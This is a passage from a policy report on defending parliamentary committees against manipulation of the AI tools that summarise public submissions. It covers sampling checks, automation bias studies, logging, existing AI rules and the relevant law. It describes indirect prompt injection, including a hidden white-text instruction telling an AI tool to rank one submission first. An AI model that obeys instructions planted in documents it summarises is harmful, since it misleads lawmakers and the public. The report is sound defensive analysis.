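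Asking submitters whether they used AI would achieve little, because a dishonest campaign would deny it, while honest people would admit it, including those who used a chatbot because they write poorly in the committee's language. It would be more useful for the form to ask who paid for the submission, who drafted it and whether the same person helped with others. Staff could then group the trade association's twenty allies before the tool counts them. The US House already requires non-government witnesses at its hearings to disclose related federal contracts and payments from foreign governments, but this rule does not cover everyone who sends in a document. An adviser could still lie on the form, but a false declaration is easier to punish than a failure to volunteer the information.

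### Checking a summary against the originals

A clerk can disprove a gross exaggeration by reading a random sample of the submissions. Suppose the summary states that most witnesses want a longer transition, but only 90 of the 400 submissions ask for one. In a sample of 40, about nine would ask for it, and the number would nearly always be between 4 and 14, far short of half. Reading 40 submissions at five minutes each takes three hours and twenty minutes. A sample of this size could not settle a close case, such as 190 out of 400.

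Random samples are poor at finding a single false figure, so the clerk should list the few numbers in the summary that could change a member's vote and trace each one to its source. The list would include the association's claim that a ban would cut rapeseed yields by 40%, which the clerk would trace to one interested party.

Staff can also run two different tools on the same evidence. The IPU recommends combining models against some attacks, where the benefit justifies the cost, so that one can catch what fools another. If a planted instruction misleads each tool 10% of the time and the failures are independent, it misleads both in

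0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of cases. If the tools fail on the same texts, the figure stays at 10%. The truth is probably somewhere between, since many published attacks work on several companies' models. Two honest summaries also differ in emphasis, so staff should compare answers to fixed questions, such as how many submissions oppose the ban. Both tools will repeat the 40% figure, because it is in the evidence.

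If a summary lists only the five most common themes, a campaign can keep a rival's argument out of it by sending many letters on other themes. To prevent this, the committee could also require a list of points that only one or two submitters raised, with their names. A planted claim would be guaranteed a place on that list too, but members would see who made it and that nobody else did.

### How often people catch the errors

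These checks depend on people, who tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The background section of *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when a clerk repeats "most witnesses". In errors of omission, they miss a problem that the tool did not flag, as when a clerk never learns of the bee-keepers' evidence. The paper's own experiments concern AI models rather than people.

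The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a summary of four hundred documents takes a lot of effort, so a clerk doing it is in roughly the same position as the participants for whom corrections took extra effort.

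*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied a task closer to a clerk's work, checking AI-generated answers. It compared different aids: the original PDF, the passages the system had retrieved, and an explanation written by an LLM. People who saw the LLM's explanation accepted more answers and detected fewer errors, although they did not trust the explanation more than the PDF. For lists and summaries, accuracy was highest with the PDF, but the study reports this only as a numerical difference. A parliament should therefore be wary of a tool that generates justifications for its own summaries, and should link each summary directly to the original document.

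*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it compared a group from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. But the study measured only errors of commission. Its participants also decided before seeing the advice, which reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. A clerk who reads the AI summary before any of the submissions lacks this protection because they have not yet formed a view.

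Expertise also helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. Committee clerks are experts doing their real job, so the worst laboratory results may not apply to them, but they have far less time per document than most experts in a study.

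The claim that human review suffices is therefore too strong. A careful clerk with the original open will often catch a summary that contradicts it, but will probably miss an argument that the summary leaves out, and cannot catch a false figure that the tool has copied correctly. These experiments also tested mistakes rather than deliberate manipulation, and a lobbyist can choose an error that looks plausible. An inexpensive improvement would be for the clerk to read the forty sampled submissions and note their main points before opening the summary, so that the clerk forms an opinion of them first.

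### Logs, incident reports and corrections

If a member suspects that somebody manipulated a briefing, investigators need to know what text the model received. A useful log holds the exact prompt, the model's version, its output and the clerk's changes. Saving the submissions alone is not enough, because the text a converter extracts from a PDF may differ from what a person sees on the page.

Such logs are sensitive because they would contain confidential drafts and constituents' problems, and would show which questions each member's staff were asking. Members might refuse to use a tool if party managers or the government could read its records. A parliament could store the logs separately, let staff open them only for a recorded reason, and delete them a fixed time after the committee issues its report.

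An incident report should go to the committee's chair, everyone who received the summary, and any other committee that has the same document. The supplier needs it too, since the same text may manipulate its other customers' systems. Publishing the case would warn other parliaments, but the committee should first ask the sender for an explanation.

An error has to be corrected everywhere it was repeated. If the 40% figure reached a briefing, a published report and a speech, removing the submission from the website corrects none of them. Staff can reissue the briefing, the committee can publish a correction to its report, and the member can correct the speech through the chamber's usual procedure. A visible notice is better than a silent deletion because people who copied the figure need to know why they should stop using it.

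### What existing rules cover

The US House's AI policy, announced in September 2024, defines permitted and prohibited uses, and each proposed new use goes through a cybersecurity review (Committee on House Administration, 2024). The committee also met suppliers of transcription services and constituent mail software to explain the rules and ask about their plans for AI. *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) stresses protecting sensitive information. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that current guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or use AI to decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. These prohibitions cover staff use of AI but not attempts by outsiders to manipulate it.

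Enforcement is weak. In theory, staff who break the House rules could lose access, be dismissed, be fined or even go to prison, but nobody the reporters asked knew of any formal punishment. Finding violations depends mostly on staff reporting colleagues or themselves. Some offices do more, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin's, which requires AI training and holds unannounced spot checks. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* tells staff to check AI output for errors and report suspected misuse. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI?*, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, said the IT offices had approved tools without providing much training.

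Wilson told FedScoop that the Senate's framework sorts tools into two tiers by the data they may handle, with non-sensitive data in the lower tier and official Senate data in the upper. This makes sense for protecting confidentiality but not for preventing manipulation, because a lobbyist's published paper is not sensitive, yet it is more likely to contain a planted instruction than a senator's private notes. The March 2026 memo that 404 Media published assures staff that Copilot Chat protects their data and refers them to their office's rules and the Senate's AI policy, which is not public.

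The European Parliament's decision of February 2026 was also about confidentiality. The Parliament switched off writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries on official tablets and phones, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Some of these features sent data to outside servers, and Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes an internal email saying that the Parliament was still assessing how much. The email urged members to consider similar precautions on private devices they use for work. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns*, an AI-generated database entry, classes the episode as a hazard with no reported harm. The decision may have reduced manipulation by accident, because features that summarise web pages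 or emails process text written by strangers, although members could still paste the same text into a public chatbot.

The Parliament was preparing wider rules in November. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they are based on being open about using AI, keeping sensitive files out of public tools, and checking all work before it goes out. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since April 2024, as The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reported, but members have no such duty. Making the new rules binding on members may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure. Checking could also take a lot of time. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove legal advice that one member had received from an AI tool. On 12 November, members voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution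 that calls for human oversight of AI in EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

The clearest treatment of manipulation comes from the executive rather than a legislature, in the UK Government's AI Playbook. The playbook gives the example of an email attachment containing an instruction that takes effect when a model summarises the message. It recommends filtering prompts and outputs, logging every prompt, auditing the logs for injection, and having a person review an action before the model carries it out. *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes the playbook as intended for departments, arm's length bodies and public sector organisations, so Parliament would have to choose to adopt the advice.

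Two of the Playbook's recommendations are poorly suited to a legislature. It advises blocking users who inject prompts, but in an indirect attack the user is the innocent clerk, and the sender may have a right to submit evidence. It also suggests running all correspondence through a detector of AI-written text to counter floods of fake letters, but this would flag constituents who had help from a chatbot and miss false letters written by people.

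The IPU gives thorough advice on protecting training data but little on the documents an AI system is given to read. It recommends guarding against poisoning by limiting who can change the training set, checking the data and monitoring the model afterwards. Its advice on attacks against a clerk's AI assistant is mostly that staff should be careful what they tell the assistant, check its privacy settings and review its activity logs. Only the logs would help to detect a slanted summary. The IPU's list of threats also advises sanitising prompts before they reach a public-facing assistant, which comes close to the defence a committee needs. The IPU's *Key points for parliamentary IT managers* adds audit logging and plans for responding to incidents, and its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* recommends rules on disclosing AI use.

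*Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024), an older set of 40 guidelines, includes nine on privacy and security. One of its principles is that decision makers should keep their autonomy "without manipulation". By design, the guidelines do not address particular technologies, which keeps the principles current but leaves the details to each parliament.

| Rules | Confidentiality | Accuracy | Manipulation through outside text |
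|---|---|---|---|
| US House policy and guidance | No constituent data or other sensitive material in chatbots | AI may not finalise legislation | Not among the reported prohibitions; the cybersecurity review might cover it |
| US Senate framework and memo | Tiers based on the sensitivity of data | Not addressed in the memo | Not addressed in the memo; the policy is not public |
| European Parliament device decision | The main purpose | No | Reduced as a side effect |
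| European Parliament rules in preparation | No sensitive files in public tools | Check all work | Not among the three ideas |
| UK Government Playbook | Access limits | Testing, and training against blind trust | Names direct and indirect prompt injection, with countermeasures |
| IPU guidelines | Access limits and privacy settings | Checks on training data | Covers poisoned training data and attacks on assistants, but does not name prompt injection |

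### What to require of suppliers

A parliament's contract could require its AI supplier to report security flaws within a set number of days, identify the model that answers each request, and give notice before changing it. The Playbook already calls for measured tests before any update to an AI system, and for a way to return to the earlier version. A parliament could make those tests specific by keeping a set of old submissions with planted instructions and false figures, and running them through the system again after each change. It should not publish the set, since suppliers could tune their products to pass the tests.

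Large parliaments can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones. A state senator with no staff will accept whatever terms come with a chatbot subscription, so parliaments might do better to buy together or share their test results.

### What the law already reaches

Existing law covers lies better than it covers manipulation. In the United States, section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes knowingly false statements on matters of substance. For Congress, it applies only to administrative matters, including documents that law or rules require people to file, and to investigations or reviews by a committee or another congressional body. The association could be liable if it knowingly gave a false yield figure to a committee investigation. The section probably wouldn't cover the same figure in a letter to a member about a bill.

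At Westminster, contempt of Parliament covers any act that obstructs either House in its work, so it can include misleading a committee. But the House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows prison terms of up to six months and fines of up to A$5,000 for a person or A$25,000 for a company. Those penalties might not deter an industry with millions at stake. Whether misleading evidence counts as contempt generally depends on what the witness knew, so contempt would be hard to use against submitters who had simply trusted a chatbot.

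Sending letters in other people's names can break several laws, depending on the motive. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, the sender must intend to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it. A company trying to delay a costly rule might meet that test, but a purely political campaign might not. New York's Attorney General obtained more than $4 million in penalties from three marketing companies over false comments on net neutrality. California's SB 1159 now specifically prohibits the practice, but only where the sender used AI.

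Computer misuse law may cover prompt injection. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent some five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that owning an email address implies consent to ordinary messages, but not to messages meant to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a committee likewise consents to receive evidence, but not commands to its software. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers sending a "command" that intentionally damages a computer, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of information. It is uncertain how courts would apply either law to a sentence in a PDF. In the UK, parliamentary privilege could also make a submission hard to use in court, because the Bill of Rights 1689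 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

Lobbying registers list lobbyists' clients but do not regulate how lobbyists write. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act excludes testimony and statements for a hearing's public record from its definition of a lobbying contact. The UK's register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client, so an association's in-house adviser who writes only to a committee does not have to register.

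The rules for agents of foreign governments are stricter. Under FARA, the US law under which Clock Tower X filed its contract, agents must put a conspicuous statement on the material they distribute and give a congressional committee a copy of their registration when they testify for their client. Since July 2025 the UK has required people to register political influence activities they carry out at a foreign government's direction, including approaches to MPs. Covert agents will ignore both laws, but prosecutors can then charge them with breaking these laws without proving what the AI tool did.

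### Hidden text in a true document

Suppose the association signs its submission, declares its client and gets every figure right, but includes an instruction, in white text hidden from readers, for any AI tool to put the submission first. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the law on false statements does not apply. Nobody has impersonated anyone, and the lobbying register is in order. Computer misuse law might apply, but few prosecutors would want to test it on one sentence. The House of Commons could treat the sentence as a contempt, but only by deciding so afterwards. In the United States, a law against corruptly obstructing a congressional inquiry might apply if the submission were made to an investigation, but it is doubtful that the law covers ordinary work on a bill.

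Brazilian judges could fine lawyers for hidden commands because courts have rules against bad-faith conduct by the parties. A committee can add a similar rule to its call for evidence. The rule would prohibit text that differs in substance from what a reader sees, as well as any instruction, visible or hidden, to software that processes the submission. It would allow honest image descriptions for blind readers and quoted examples in evidence about AI security. If staff find a breach, they could keep the document out of the AI tool, read it themselves and publish it with a note. The committee would not have to prove that the instruction worked or that the sender wrote it, and would still consider the evidence.

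### Disclosures that chatbots leave out

FARA requires the foreign agent to disclose its sponsor, but does not require a chatbot that later summarises the agent's page to repeat the disclosure. Clock Tower X's websites name Israel as their sponsor at the bottom of each page, but in one test Perplexity and Copilot did not mention the sponsorship. The publisher may therefore comply with the law even though the chatbot's reader does not learn who paid. This is likely to happen because a search tool that retrieves only the passage closest to a question can easily miss the footer.

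The Justice Department could ask foreign agents to name the sponsor in the opening sentence, beside the claims a chatbot is likely to quote. A legislature could also require its supplier to check the websites its chatbot cites against those named in public FARA filings and show the sponsor next to the link. This would not help with a website that a domestic trade association runs under a neutral name. The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't require a label on such a site, so the chatbot may have no disclosure to pass on.
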